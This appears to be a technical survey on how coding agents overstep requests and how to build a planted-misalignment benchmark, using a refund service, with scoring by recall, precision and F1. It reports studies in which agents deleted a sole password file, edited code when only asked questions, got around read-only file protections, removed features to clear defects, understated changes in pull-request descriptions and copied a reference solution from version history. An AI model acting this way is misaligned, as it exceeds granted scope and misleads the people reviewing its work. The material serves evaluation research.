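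In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories. A language model searched the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded claims that the log didn't support, which left 16,118 episodes.

Overreach, where the agent went beyond the stated scope, occurred in 10.2 percent of the episodes. Faulty implementation occurred in 17.8 percent. The most common complaint, at 38.3 percent, was that the agent had violated an explicit constraint. An episode could have more than one label.

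These percentages are shares of complaints, not of sessions. The overreach figure amounts to about 1,640 episodes, so at most 8 percent of sessions contain a recorded one. The true rate of overreach could be higher or lower than that, because the logs include only what developers objected to in writing. They omit cases where a developer deletes an unwanted function without comment or never notices it.

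Tang and colleagues expect the logs to capture overreach more completely than small coding errors, which developers often fix without comment. But developers tend to notice a coding error when something breaks, while an unrequested endpoint may go unnoticed for years. The figures therefore don't establish how much more common faulty code is than extra code.

In some overreach episodes, the agent treated a question for discussion as permission to edit the code, and in others it added infrastructure or architectural changes to a narrow task. In 39 percent of all overreach episodes, the agent had also misread what the developer wanted. Some of the code from those episodes was probably an attempt at a requirement, which would make it an incorrect implementation.

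Two annotators checked 200 of the episodes and judged 93 percent to be genuine. On a separate sample of 100, they agreed about the type of complaint in 79 percent of cases, and the language model matched their final labels in 84 percent. Between February 2025 and April 2026, overreach fell as a share of all complaints while violations of explicit constraints rose.

### Unrequested actions

An agent can also exceed a request without adding any code. If somebody asks it to tidy a folder, it may delete a file they wanted to keep. Unrequested code stays in the program and runs whenever something triggers it, whereas an action like this happens once, while the agent is working, and may leave nothing in the program. Comparing code with its specification can reveal only unrequested code, so a reviewer needs a record of the agent's commands, or of the files before and after, to find unrequested actions.

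Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, kept both kinds of record while agents carried out 500 benign tasks. In one task, the agent had to clean up a folder that held two junk files and an old configuration file with the only copy of a system's passwords. Three of the four agent products in the researchers' example deleted the passwords. The researchers used fixed rules to judge whether each run had crossed a boundary. A human review of 50 runs agreed fairly well with the rules (Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The rules flagged every violation that the review found, but about a quarter of their flags were false positives, all in one type of scenario.

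For 76 of the scenarios, the researchers wrote two versions of the prompt, one that stated which actions the user had authorised and one that didn't. The table shows the percentage of runs in which Claude Code, with three models, did something unauthorised.

| Model | With the scope statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0 | 17.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9 | 21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9 | 15.8 |

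The effect was much smaller in a broader test that also varied the wording, the files and other features of the scenarios. The difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 points. A scope statement evidently matters a great deal in the 76 scenarios.

The choice of agent product made a larger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 percent of runs in Claude Code but 1.1 percent in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing.

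Qu and colleagues note that if a test gives an agent a list of authorised actions, the agent only needs to match its behaviour to the list, so the test no longer measures whether it can infer the limits. Similarly, if a test of a reviewing agent included "no bulk refunds" in the refund specification, it wouldn't measure whether the agent can recognise an addition that nobody thought to forbid, although writing that rule down is good practice in a real project.

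### Questions that led to edits

When an agent edits a program without being asked, the unrequested action also produces unrequested code. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut each of 100 real coding sessions at a natural point and had a language model play the user from there. In one scenario, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. GPT-5.6 Terra still edited files in 6 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. In one session, the user asked why Kimi K3 had chosen a certain way of handling failures. The model agreed with the implied criticism, edited three files, and added another change that the user had never mentioned.

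To check these results, a person reviewed ten of the sessions without seeing the language model's verdicts, and agreed with seven of them (kappa 0.44). The other three disagreements came from the two readings of the specification's silence. In those sessions, the agent had edited only comments, Markdown text or a background document. The reviewer thought such edits didn't matter, but the scoring rules counted every edit.

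Lim and Neo kept the strict rule because an unstated exception for minor edits would have changed what they were measuring. They estimate from the ten sessions that only 55 percent of the flagged cases would count under the reviewer's looser reading. The sample is tiny, but the disagreement was over whether the agent had edited a file, which is a much clearer test than whether code is "implied by the specification".

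In another scenario, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. When the project had no rule about such files, each model got around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. An agent might reasonably have taken the error for a broken permission that needed repair. The researchers then added a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still got around the protection in 13 sessions. The missing rule therefore seems to explain the behaviour of the first two models, but only part of Kimi K3's.

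### Little evidence on detection

Nearly all of these studies measure whether agents write extra code or take extra actions. There is much less evidence about whether agents notice extra code in somebody else's work, and we can't infer much about this from an agent's own tendency to add an unrequested endpoint.

The methods behind the rates also relied on reference code that an auditor may not have. Do and colleagues' program compared each result with the original files, and Patel and colleagues gave their language model the developers' version alongside the agent's. With such a reference, an addition shows up as a difference between two pieces of code. A reviewer who has only the code and its specification must decide, for each thing the code does, whether any requirement justifies it. The excess check in SusVibes is the closest to this task, but its results don't include measured recall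 or precision.

SciCoQA, which checks code against research papers, provides more direct evidence. Its leading models did worst on code that the paper doesn't describe. Trail of Bits' audit procedure includes a separate search for undocumented behaviour but comes without figures on how well it works.

Reviewers often start from the agent's own summary of a change, which may leave out code that the specification did not ask for. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches with the code in 1.7 percent of the descriptions that agents attach when they submit changes for review. One recurring type was a description that understated the scope of the change. The study recommends automated checks for these mismatches. Until those exist, it advises reviewers to be suspicious of a description that seems too short for the amount of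 code. That might expose a bulk endpoint in a change labelled "send refund emails".

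## Building a test codebase with planted misalignments

A team can measure how well an agent finds misalignments by planting some in code the team knows well. No published study seems to have planted all three types in ordinary software and then had coding agents look for them. The closest is Baumgärtner and Gurevych's study, which planted all three types in scientific code, but the models read the code in a single prompt instead of exploring it as agents do.

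Like Zhong and colleagues, who built SpecGuardBench, other researchers have planted defects that break a written requirement or rule. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) planted 46 such defects in three small services, one of which handles payments. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) planted an average of 74 in each of 165 command-line programs. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) planted 31 in ten open-source projects.

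| Study | Specification | Who planted the defects | Types covered | How the researchers verified them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgärtner and Gurevych | Research paper | GPT-5 | All three | Confirmed that the text to be changed was in the original code |
| Zhong and colleagues | Single requirements from a feature description | Claude Opus 5 | Broken requirements, not sorted by type | Project tests, an input that shows the difference, a second model, two people on a sample |
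| Sion and April | Ten requirements per service | The authors, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7-Plus | Broken requirements, not sorted by type | Each defect had to pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones |
| Egashira and colleagues | Long specification written from the program's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | Broken requirements, not sorted by type | The intended test had to fail and most others pass, followed by an audit |
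| Wynter | Project rules and conventions | The author | Forbidden code, missing tests and broken references | A program had to find the defect after the change and not before |

Apart from Baumgärtner and Gurevych, these researchers planted only code that breaks something, so there is little precedent for planting extra code that breaks nothing. Their methods can still be combined to test for missing, incorrect and extraneous implementations. The refund service is an example of such a test, but nobody has run agents on it.

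### Mutation testing and fault injection

In mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s, programmers plant defects in a program to check whether its tests catch them. They make many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as "greater than" replaced by "greater than or equal to", and run the tests on every mutant. A test that fails on a mutant "kills" it, and the share of mutants killed is the mutation score. A surviving mutant reveals a mistake that the tests would not catch. Fault injection is the broader practice of deliberately causing any kind of fault, such as cutting a network connection, to see how a system responds.

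Mutants are artificial, but Sion and April cite earlier research that found a correlation between killing mutants and detecting real faults.

Traditional tools create mutants by applying fixed rules to the code, such as deleting a line or swapping an operator. Such a change might break one requirement, several or none, so Egashira and colleagues had a model write each mutant to violate a particular requirement. Fixed rules also won't remove a feature from six files or add an unrequested bulk refund endpoint.

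### Twelve requirements and a clean base

The specification of the refund service has twelve requirements:

1. A manager must approve any refund above $500 before the service pays it.
2. If a refund has waited 24 hours for approval, the service emails the managers a reminder.
3. Only support staff can issue refunds.
4. Every refund must have a written reason.
5. The deadline for requesting a refund is 30 days after delivery.
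6. The refunds on an order must never add up to more than the customer paid.
7. If a request arrives twice with the same request number, the service pays it only once.
8. The money goes back to the card that paid for the order.
9. If the card company refuses a refund, the service marks it as failed.
10. The service emails the customer a receipt for every refund it pays.
11. The service records which employee issued each refund.
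12. Every night, the service sends the finance team a list of the refunds it paid that day.

The wording needs care. If the fifth requirement read "reject requests made more than 30 days after delivery", code with a shorter deadline would satisfy it, because that code would reject all of those requests and some earlier ones.

The team starts from code that satisfies all twelve requirements and writes a check for each one. The expected results should come from the requirement's wording, not from running the code. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) warns that a reference program checked against its own output will match perfectly, so an error in it can go undetected indefinitely.

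The twelve checks don't show whether the base code already does something extra. To find out, the team lists every endpoint, scheduled job, outgoing message and stored field, and looks for a requirement that calls for or implies each one. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) automates a version of this for Java. Its tool flags any requirement with no linked code and any public piece of code with no linked requirement. That could catch an unrequested endpoint, but probably not an unrequested action inside a function that is linked to a requirement. The team should remove any extra behaviour it finds or add a requirement that covers it.

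The base also needs ordinary supporting code, such as a database connection, log messages and helper functions. Without it, the planted extras would be the only code that no requirement mentions.

### The nine planted misalignments

| Type | What the team changes | What reveals the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The service no longer recognises repeated requests (requirement 7). | Two identical requests for $20 on a $100 order pay out $40. |
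| Missing | The service no longer sends receipts (requirement 10). | A customer gets a refund but no email. |
| Missing | The service no longer sends the nightly list (requirement 12). | The finance team receives nothing after a day with refunds. |
| Incorrect | The approval limit is $5,000 (requirement 1). | A $2,000 refund goes out without approval. |
| Incorrect | The 30 days run from the order date (requirement 5). | The service refuses a request made 35 days after the order and 20 days after delivery. |
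| Incorrect | The money goes to the first card in the customer's account (requirement 8). | A customer who paid with their second card gets the refund on their first. |
| Extraneous | A new endpoint issues refunds in bulk. | Another program can call it and refund 50 orders at once. |
| Extraneous | The payment function also posts the customer's name to a staff chat channel. | A message appears after each refund. |
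| Extraneous | The service labels a customer "high risk" after three refunds in a year. | The customer's record changes after the third refund. |

To create a missing implementation, the team deletes the feature and everything that refers to it. For the receipt, that means the function, the call to it, the email template, the setting for the sender's address, the tests and the paragraph in the README. The mail library stays because the approval reminder also uses it.

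The usual advice for planting bugs works when the edit changes a value, but not when it deletes a feature. *WitnessGym* (2026) instructs a model to keep its edit small and in the project's style, and to leave tests and configuration files alone. If the model deleted a feature under these instructions, the feature's tests would remain, and their failures would reveal what was missing.

To plant an incorrect implementation, the team changes one value, date or source of data. It also has to change or remove any comment or test that states the right version.

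Extraneous code has to obey all twelve requirements, so the bulk endpoint must send each refund through the normal payment function, with the same approval step and staff check. If it skipped approval, it would break the first requirement, and an agent could find it by starting from the specification. The three extras are in different kinds of places so that a search for endpoints would find only the first. All three count as extraneous if the specification forbids anything it doesn't require or imply, but a looser reading would allow them.

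A team can also create misalignments by editing the specification instead of the code. If it removed the twelfth requirement, the code for the nightly list would become extraneous. That code would still fit the rest of the project well, because it was part of the original design. Adding a requirement that the code doesn't meet would create a missing implementation without the team having to delete any code.

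It can be hard to cut exactly one requirement and leave a description that reads naturally. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, used GPT-5-mini to remove one constraint from each of about 2,200 programming tasks. According to another model used as a judge, exactly one detail was missing in 85 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark, but only 61 to 82 percent of the shortened descriptions read like something a real user would write. That share was at least 96 percent when GPT-5-mini instead made the wording vaguer or added typing errors.

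### Checking that each plant breaks one requirement

Before combining the planted misalignments, the team makes nine versions of the service, each with one misalignment, and runs the twelve checks on every version. Six of the 108 results should be failures, one for each missing or incorrect implementation. The three versions with extraneous code should pass all twelve checks, so each needs another check that detects the extra behaviour in that version only.

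An unexpected failure may be caused by the check rather than the planted misalignment. For example, the check for the 24-hour reminder might request a $2,000 refund and wait a day. In the version with the $5,000 limit, the service pays the refund immediately, so nobody gets a reminder and the check fails. The planted misalignment hasn't broken the reminder requirement, which covers only refunds that are waiting. Requesting a $6,000 refund would make the check work in both versions.

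Egashira and colleagues found that only 32 percent of the models' first mutants failed exactly the one test they were meant to fail. They kept the best candidates and had an agent refine them, which raised the share to 73 percent. The other 27 percent don't necessarily break more than one requirement, because several tests can cover the same requirement.

Once each planted misalignment works alone, the team puts all nine into one version and runs the checks again. Six checks should fail. A different number would mean that some of the misalignments interfere with each other. Keeping them in separate files helps. Wynter did this so that one edit could not accidentally fix two defects.

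### The clean copy

The team also keeps a version without the planted misalignments and gives it to the agent in a separate session, with the same instructions. Any misalignment the agent reports there is a false alarm, unless it has found a real defect that the team missed. The six untouched requirements in the planted version can also reveal false alarms, but an agent that has just found several real problems may judge the rest of the code differently.

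An agent may report or change more in a clean copy of the codebase than expected. Wynter asked Claude Code to review five correct changes and fix any problems, repeating each review five times. It edited the code in 16 of the 25 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in all 25 with Sonnet 5.5. With Fable 5.1, it edited the code in 20 runs and removed the new feature in the other five. These figures count edits rather than reported problems, and an instruction to fix problems implies that there are some.

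The clean copy can also contain harmless features that look suspicious. In the refund service, the team could call the approval step "supervisor sign-off", move the $500 limit to a configuration file and add a function that converts dollars to cents. An agent that reports any of these is reacting to how the code looks. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses a similar method on records of agents' actions, pairing each record that contains a planted fault with a matching record that doesn't. In one type of pair, the faulty record gains a claim about an action the agent never took, while the matching record gains a claim that the record supports.

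### Rule violations in ten open-source projects

For a November 2026 study, Wynter wrote 30 pull requests (proposed code changes) for established projects, each adding a small feature. Of these, 25 contained a total of 31 planted defects and five were correct. Most of the defects broke a project rule. For example, one project doesn't allow service code to print to the console, and another requires a test for every new command. The agents could read some of these rules in the projects' instruction files, but had to infer others from the code.

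Before opening each pull request, Wynter wrote a specification for a scoring program that checks for the planted defect. Claude Code, using three models, then reviewed and repaired each pull request. It worked alone or with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that reports where each violation is and what the repair should achieve. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent repaired every defect and the code still compiled and kept its new feature.

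| Model | Alone | With CodeAssure's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46 | 90 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45 | 93 |

Wynter's company makes CodeAssure, as the paper discloses. The company had configured it with each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke, and CodeAssure detected all 31 defects, seven of them only partly. The agents with CodeAssure also had different instructions and could make a second attempt. The results therefore show that an agent does better when it is told which rule the code breaks and where, but not that CodeAssure is better than another checker with the same rules, and Wynter doesn't claim that it is.

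Without CodeAssure, each model repaired the defect in 14 or 15 of 15 runs when the code alone revealed it, as with a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. When the defect broke a rule about the project's architecture or process, the models succeeded in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs. A test made up of defects like the renamed function would therefore be a poor measure of an agent's ability to check code against a specification.

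The study also shows why asking for reports is safer than asking for repairs. Working alone, Fable 5.1 removed the new feature in 44 of 125 runs, which also removed the defect. If Wynter had checked only whether the defect was gone, Fable would have scored 80 percent instead of 45.

### Clues that give a plant away

An agent can find a deleted feature without reading the specification if something in the repository still refers to it. In the refund service, an agent could infer from an unused email template that receipts are missing, and from an empty request-number column in the database that duplicate protection is missing. Even a single line can matter, as the unused import did in *The Specification as Quality Gate*.

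Comments and documentation can also contradict an altered value. *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026) planted errors in a specification rather than in code. The researchers also edited any explanatory text that mentioned an altered quantity, so that the specification would not contradict itself.

Real projects contain such clues, and a good reviewer uses them, so the team should also run the agent without the specification to see how much of its score depends on the clues.

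Version history reveals even more, because an agent can compare the planted version with an earlier one and see every change. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that found the reference solution in an earlier commit and submitted an almost identical copy. The safest approach is to copy the finished files into a new repository with a single commit, leaving out compiled files and generated documentation that may date from before the change. The answer key and the clean copy should be on another machine. If the project is public, the agent also shouldn't have internet access, since it could download the original.

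### Plants that a model wrote

A model can write planted misalignments quickly, but may leave clues that a person wouldn't. Egashira and colleagues found that some of the mutants their model wrote copied values from the test they were meant to fail. One mutant of hostctl, a tool that manages a computer's list of website addresses, failed only when the user added exactly "site1.test", "site2.test" and "site3.test". When the researchers told the model to change the program's logic instead, it wrote a mutant that dropped all but the first of any three addresses. Both mutants failed only the intended test, so an automatic check for isolation could not tell them apart.

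In the refund service, a similar planted misalignment might skip approval only for order number 1234. That breaks the first requirement, but an agent might notice it just because it looks like sabotage.

A model might also detect misalignments more easily if a similar model planted them, because both may find the same mistakes plausible. The evidence is mixed. GPT-5 did much better on the discrepancies it had planted in scientific code than on real ones, but Claude Opus 5 showed no obvious advantage on the violations it wrote for SpecGuardBench. In Egashira and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the mutants, yet its tests killed only 38 percent of them, compared with 56 percent for Claude Opus 5's tests. Neither model saw the mutants while writing the tests, so this result may not apply to an agent that reads the planted code.

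Sion and April reduced the risk by having two models from outside the experiment write two of their three services, along with the faults. A team with less time could have one model write half the planted faults and a person write the rest, then compare the agent's results on each half.

Some planted faults are too easy to be informative. Sion and April compared tests a model wrote in the same session as the program with tests it wrote in a fresh session. The fresh-session tests detected more faults, 95 percent against 85, but the two sets did equally well on 34 of the 46 faults. On the equipment-loan service, both found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run, so the results there showed no difference between them. Replacing the easy faults would make it easier to compare agents, but the remaining faults would be unusually hard, so the score would no longer estimate how many ordinary defects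 an agent finds.

### Plants that change nothing

Some code changes, called equivalent mutants in mutation testing, don't affect what the program does. Suppose the refund service stores amounts as whole cents and requires approval when an amount is greater than 50,000. Changing the condition to "at least 50,001" looks like an error, but every refund is still handled the same way. An agent would be right not to report this change, but if the answer key included it, the agent would be marked as having missed an error.

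*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) therefore counts a mutant as useful only if it compiles, differs from every other mutant and isn't equivalent to the original. Asking a model isn't a reliable enough way to decide whether two versions are equivalent. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) analyses 129 wrong answers to that question. One recurring mistake was to consider a statement without using what the earlier code had guaranteed. In the refund service, a model could make this mistake if it ignored the fact that amounts are always whole cents.

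It is more reliable to require an input on which the two versions behave differently, as Zhong and colleagues did. They also required the difference to be the same on every run. Finding such an input can take thought. If a customer asks twice for a full refund of a $100 order, the service without duplicate protection still pays only once, because the sixth requirement stops it from refunding more than the customer paid. The missing protection shows only when the refund is partial, so the table's example uses $20.

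Failing to find an input that exposes a change doesn't prove that the change is harmless. Sion and April also used automatically generated mutants, and excluded those that neither the visible nor the hidden tests detected, because they were probably equivalent to the original code. This is practical, but it may also remove real defects that are hard to trigger. With nine planted misalignments, a team can examine each one by hand.

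A change can also alter the program's behavior without violating the specification. If the service required approval at exactly $500 as well as above it, the first requirement would still hold, so the answer key shouldn't list such a change as an incorrect implementation.

### Ambiguous requirements

The refund deadline is 30 days after delivery, but an order may arrive in two parcels a week apart. The specification doesn't define which delivery counts, so an agent could reasonably report the code as misaligned whichever date it uses.

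Gaps like this are common, even in widely used benchmarks. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026), an industry report, found 75 issues in the requirements among the 222 items it analysed, and one requirement defect had gone unnoticed for more than a year. Akli and colleagues ran their defect detector on the benchmarks' original task descriptions before planting any defects. It flagged some as under-specified, and manual inspection confirmed 72 percent of those.

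To find the gaps, two people can separately write down what the service should do in each of several borderline cases. Where their answers differ, the team rewords the requirement, in this case perhaps to "30 days after the last parcel arrives".

The team could also leave a few gaps in the specification on purpose, to see whether the agent asks about them. Sion and April left five points open in the specification of their document and payment service, and kept the hidden tests from depending on them. One was whether the service should accept an empty request key. The model that worked from the specification in a fresh session raised this in three of five runs, and in all five once it had also seen the code. The model that had written the program never raised it. The team should list any such gaps separately from the nine planted misalignments, because the code doesn't contradict the specification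 at these points.

### Unplanned defects

Code that passes twelve checks can still contain mistakes, and an agent that finds one should get credit for it. Wynter discovered after the experiment that four of the pull requests didn't compile, for reasons unrelated to the planted defects. Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that their specifications, tests and mutants all inherit any bugs in the original programs. In a few cases, the tests even required the program to crash at a particular line.

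The checks can be wrong as well. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* reports 28 defects in the programs that graded its benchmark. The researchers had first blamed the model for all but one. Sion and April discovered after their runs that their software couldn't execute tests that repeat with different inputs, which are common. It had recorded these tests as failing on every program, including the correct one, which accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they had counted as invalid. They learned of this because the model that had written the program responded that its code hadn't caused the failures.

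The team can catch some of these mistakes with a trial run on the clean copy, using an agent that won't take part in the main test. A person then compares each report with the specification and the code. If a report is right, the team repairs the base code, rebuilds the planted versions from it and runs all the checks again.

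## Scoring what the agent reports

An agent that audits the refund service writes its reports in its own words, which differ from the team's wording in the answer key. Someone has to decide which report refers to which of the nine planted misalignments before computing recall or precision.

### Matching a report to the answer key

A report can match the answer key on the location, the fault and the type of misalignment. The fault matters most. Suppose an agent flags the right line, which compares a refund with $5,000, but says only that the number should be a named constant. A programmer who followed that advice would leave the incorrect limit unchanged.

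In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Claude reviewed the interest-rate function five times and each time objected to something other than the planted fault. It scored zero out of five, but would have scored five if any complaint about the function had counted.

Rules based on location take little compute but can make this mistake. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of models for code review, counts a report as correct if it names the right file, comes within five lines of the known problem and gives a compatible category. If the file is right but the line or category isn't, Claude Opus 4.6 judges the report and can award half a point. The fixed rule settles about 70 percent of cases without a model, but it doesn't check the explanation. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares keywords as well as locations, which helps, but two faults in one function can share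 many of the same words.

A study of human reviewers used a stricter rule. Broccia, Vegas and Ferrari (2026), in *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection*, asked 38 master's students to check the requirements for two video games against a list of quality criteria. For each problem, the students gave its location and the reason it was a problem. Two researchers scored each reason from 0 (unrelated to the real problem) to 4 (clear and precise). A report counted as a hit only if the location was right and the reason scored above 0. A report with the right location but an unrelated reason counted as a false positive.

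One of their examples shows why the reason is needed. A requirement to calculate the "optimal" route and display it "quickly" from the available data leaves the two quoted words undefined and doesn't specify which data to use. A student who marks this requirement could have noticed either problem, and the mark alone doesn't show which.

The threshold is lenient, since a vague but somewhat relevant reason scores 1 and passes. Broccia and colleagues therefore also reported each student's median score for the reasons given for hits. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In an exploratory analysis, students with both strong working memory and strong spatial skills found problems less accurately when they had diagrams, but explained them better.

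### Filtering by rule, then asking a model

The refund test has 12 reports and nine planted misalignments, which makes 108 pairs, few enough for a person to compare by hand. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had far more pairs to compare. It took 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and identified 2,457 bugs that were already present and that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. These bugs were the answer key, and some agents submitted more than 8,000 reports to check against it.

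Their matching method has two steps:

1. A program calculates six measures of similarity for each pair, including overlapping lines, similar descriptions and shared function names. The pair goes to the second step if any one of the six passes its threshold.
2. Gemini 3.5 Flash reads both descriptions, with their line numbers and code, and decides whether fixing the cause of one bug would also fix the other.

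The filter keeps any pair that is similar in at least one respect, so a report that cites an unexpected line can still reach the judge. In a test on 17,177 pairs, of which experts had confirmed 67 as matches, the filter removed 16,708 pairs, none of them a true match. Over five runs, the judge's precision averaged 98.8 percent and its recall 97.6 percent. These figures measure the accuracy of the matching, not how many bugs an agent finds. They may also be slightly too high, because the test paired agents' reports with each other instead of with the answer key, and the researchers had partly tuned one threshold on the same projects.

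A team that uses a model as judge can check its decisions with little work. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two annotators assessed 50 reports without seeing the judge's decisions. The judge's decisions matched theirs on 48 reports, and in the other two it had wrongly rejected a true match. The researchers then read every match the judge had accepted in the whole evaluation and found one error. Accepted matches are usually few, so a team can read all of them and a sample of the rejected ones to check for both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

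The question about fixes also needs a limit. Under PROBE's instructions to the judge, two bugs match if one is part of the other, and one report can match several bugs. A report that the refund service "does not follow its refund policy" could then match six planted misalignments. The team should require a report to name the specific behaviour that is wrong.

The right location depends on the type. For an incorrect implementation, the key can give both the requirement and the faulty code. For an extraneous one, it can give only the code. A missing implementation has no faulty line, so the key should give the requirement and any place where the code could reasonably go. Similarly, when a fix only added lines, Paina and colleagues' entry points to where the missing check belongs and describes its absence.

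A fixed number of lines is a crude tolerance for matching a reported location to a defect. When Paina and colleagues audited their answer key, they accepted a location if it was in the same function, method or class as the defect. They used a ten-line limit only for code outside any of these.

### Real bugs that are not in the answer key

On the full set of projects, no agent in PROBE found more than 20.8 percent of the bugs that maintainers fixed, and at most 8.1 percent of any agent's reports matched one of those bugs. The other reports may still be correct, because maintainers were still fixing old bugs when the 18 months ended. From the rate of fixes, the researchers estimate that an agent that reported exactly the bugs fixed within five to ten years would have a precision of only 26 to 47 percent.

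Paina and colleagues checked how many unmatched reports were real by giving 100 reports from each of nine models to a panel of other models. Two models judged each report and had to demonstrate the bug on an input that a real user might supply. If they disagreed, two more models judged it, and if those also disagreed, the report got no verdict. The panel confirmed 96 percent of the reports that matched the answer key and 84 percent of those that didn't.

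The panel probably confirmed slightly too many reports. One of the researchers graded 180 of the reports without seeing the panel's verdicts, and the two agreed on 93 percent of the cases that both decided. In all nine disagreements, the panel confirmed a report that the researcher rejected. The researcher was also unsure about 43 reports, most of which the panel confirmed. Of the reports each decided, the researcher accepted 75 percent and the panel 86 percent. Most of the unmatched reports still seem to describe real bugs.

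The answer key also had errors. A model audited all 2,457 entries and rejected 209, while a person checked a sample of 100 and rejected 12. The model rejected 17 of those 100, including only six of the person's 12. The researchers kept all the entries because the model and the person hardly agreed on which were wrong.

The agents also found different kinds of bugs from the ones maintainers fixed:

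| Kind of bug | Share of agents' reports (%) | Share of maintainers' fixes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 18.5 | 9.9 |
| Boundary value not handled, such as an empty list | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| Missing branch for a kind of input the program supports | 7.7 | 18.0 |
| Documented feature that is absent or only a stub | 2.6 | 4.7 |

The categories in the last two rows are similar to missing implementations, and agents reported relatively few of them. But an unhandled boundary value is also an omission, and agents reported more of those than maintainers fixed. The agents had a summary of each project but no list of requirements, so the figures don't measure how well they would find missing implementations when working from a specification.

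### Scoring one run on the refund service

In this invented example, an agent audits the version of the refund service that has all nine planted misalignments and submits 12 reports. Each complication in the example occurs in real evaluations.

| What the agent reports | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Missing: the customer's receipt and the nightly list | 2 |
| Incorrect: the approval limit, the refund deadline and the choice of card | 3 |
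| Extraneous: the bulk endpoint | 1 |
| The approval limit again, in different words | 1 |
| A real defect that nobody planted: the service records the manager who approved a refund instead of the employee who issued it | 1 |
| False alarms | 4 |

The formulas are:

- Recall = planted misalignments found ÷ all planted misalignments
- Precision = correct reports ÷ all reports
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

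F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two. An agent that reports everything, or almost nothing, therefore can't get a high F1 from high recall or high precision alone.

The agent found six of the nine planted misalignments, so its recall is 6/9, or 67 percent. If only the first report of each planted misalignment counts as correct, the duplicate and the unplanned defect are both false alarms, so precision is 6/12, or 50 percent, and F1 is 0.57. Dropping the duplicate and counting the unplanned defect as correct raises precision to 7/11, or 64 percent, and F1 to 0.65.

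PROBE counts every report that matches a known bug as correct, even if another report has already covered that bug. RFCAudit also counts duplicates in its precision of 81.9 percent. If each of its 47 distinct bugs counted once and the 15 wrong reports were all different, its precision would be 76 percent.

The unplanned defect shouldn't change the recall figure. Adding it to the key would raise recall to 7/10, but only because the agent had found it. Broccia and colleagues added the students' valid discoveries to their key and scored all the students against the longer list. A team comparing several agents can do the same, provided it collects all the agents' discoveries before scoring and reports recall on the planted misalignments separately.

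### Recall for each type

The overall recall of 67 percent does not show that the agent found every incorrect implementation but only one of the three extraneous ones. The table also gives a 95 percent Wilson interval, a range of underlying detection rates reasonably compatible with the result.

| Type | Found | Recall (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 2 of 3 | 67 | 21–94 |
| Incorrect | 3 of 3 | 100 | 44–100 |
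| Extraneous | 1 of 3 | 33 | 6–79 |
| All | 6 of 9 | 67 | 35–88 |

The overall figure also depends on how many misalignments of each type the team plants. In SciCoQA, a set of mismatches between papers and code, 78 percent of the planted discrepancies were incorrect implementations and 12 percent were extraneous. An agent with the recall rates in this table would score 89 percent on those planted discrepancies. With the same poor recall on extraneous code, it would score 74 percent on SciCoQA's real discrepancies, almost a third of which were extraneous.

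For *k* misalignments found out of *n*, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \pm z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With one out of three, the result is about 6 to 79 percent, so the agent might overlook nearly all extraneous code or find most of it. Finding 10 out of 30 gives the same recall of 33 percent with an interval of about 19 to 51 percent. Paina and colleagues use the more cautious Clopper–Pearson interval for their panel's verdicts, which for one out of three would run from about 1 to 91 percent.

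Even the contrast between three out of three and one out of three could easily be luck. If an agent that is equally good at both types finds four of the six misalignments, it will find three of one type and one of the other 40 percent of the time. Nine planted misalignments are enough to try out the procedure and notice a possible weakness, but confirming it would take about 30 of each type.

These intervals account only for chance variation. If the team thinks of extraneous code mostly as new endpoints and plants 30 of them, it would get a precise estimate of how often the agent catches extra endpoints but learn little about whether the agent would catch an extra message sent from inside the payment function.

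### The right fault with the wrong type

An agent might report that refunds between $500 and $5,000 have no approval step and label this a missing implementation. In the answer key, this fault is classed as an incorrect implementation, because the code does attempt approval. But the agent's description is accurate, and a programmer could fix the fault from it.

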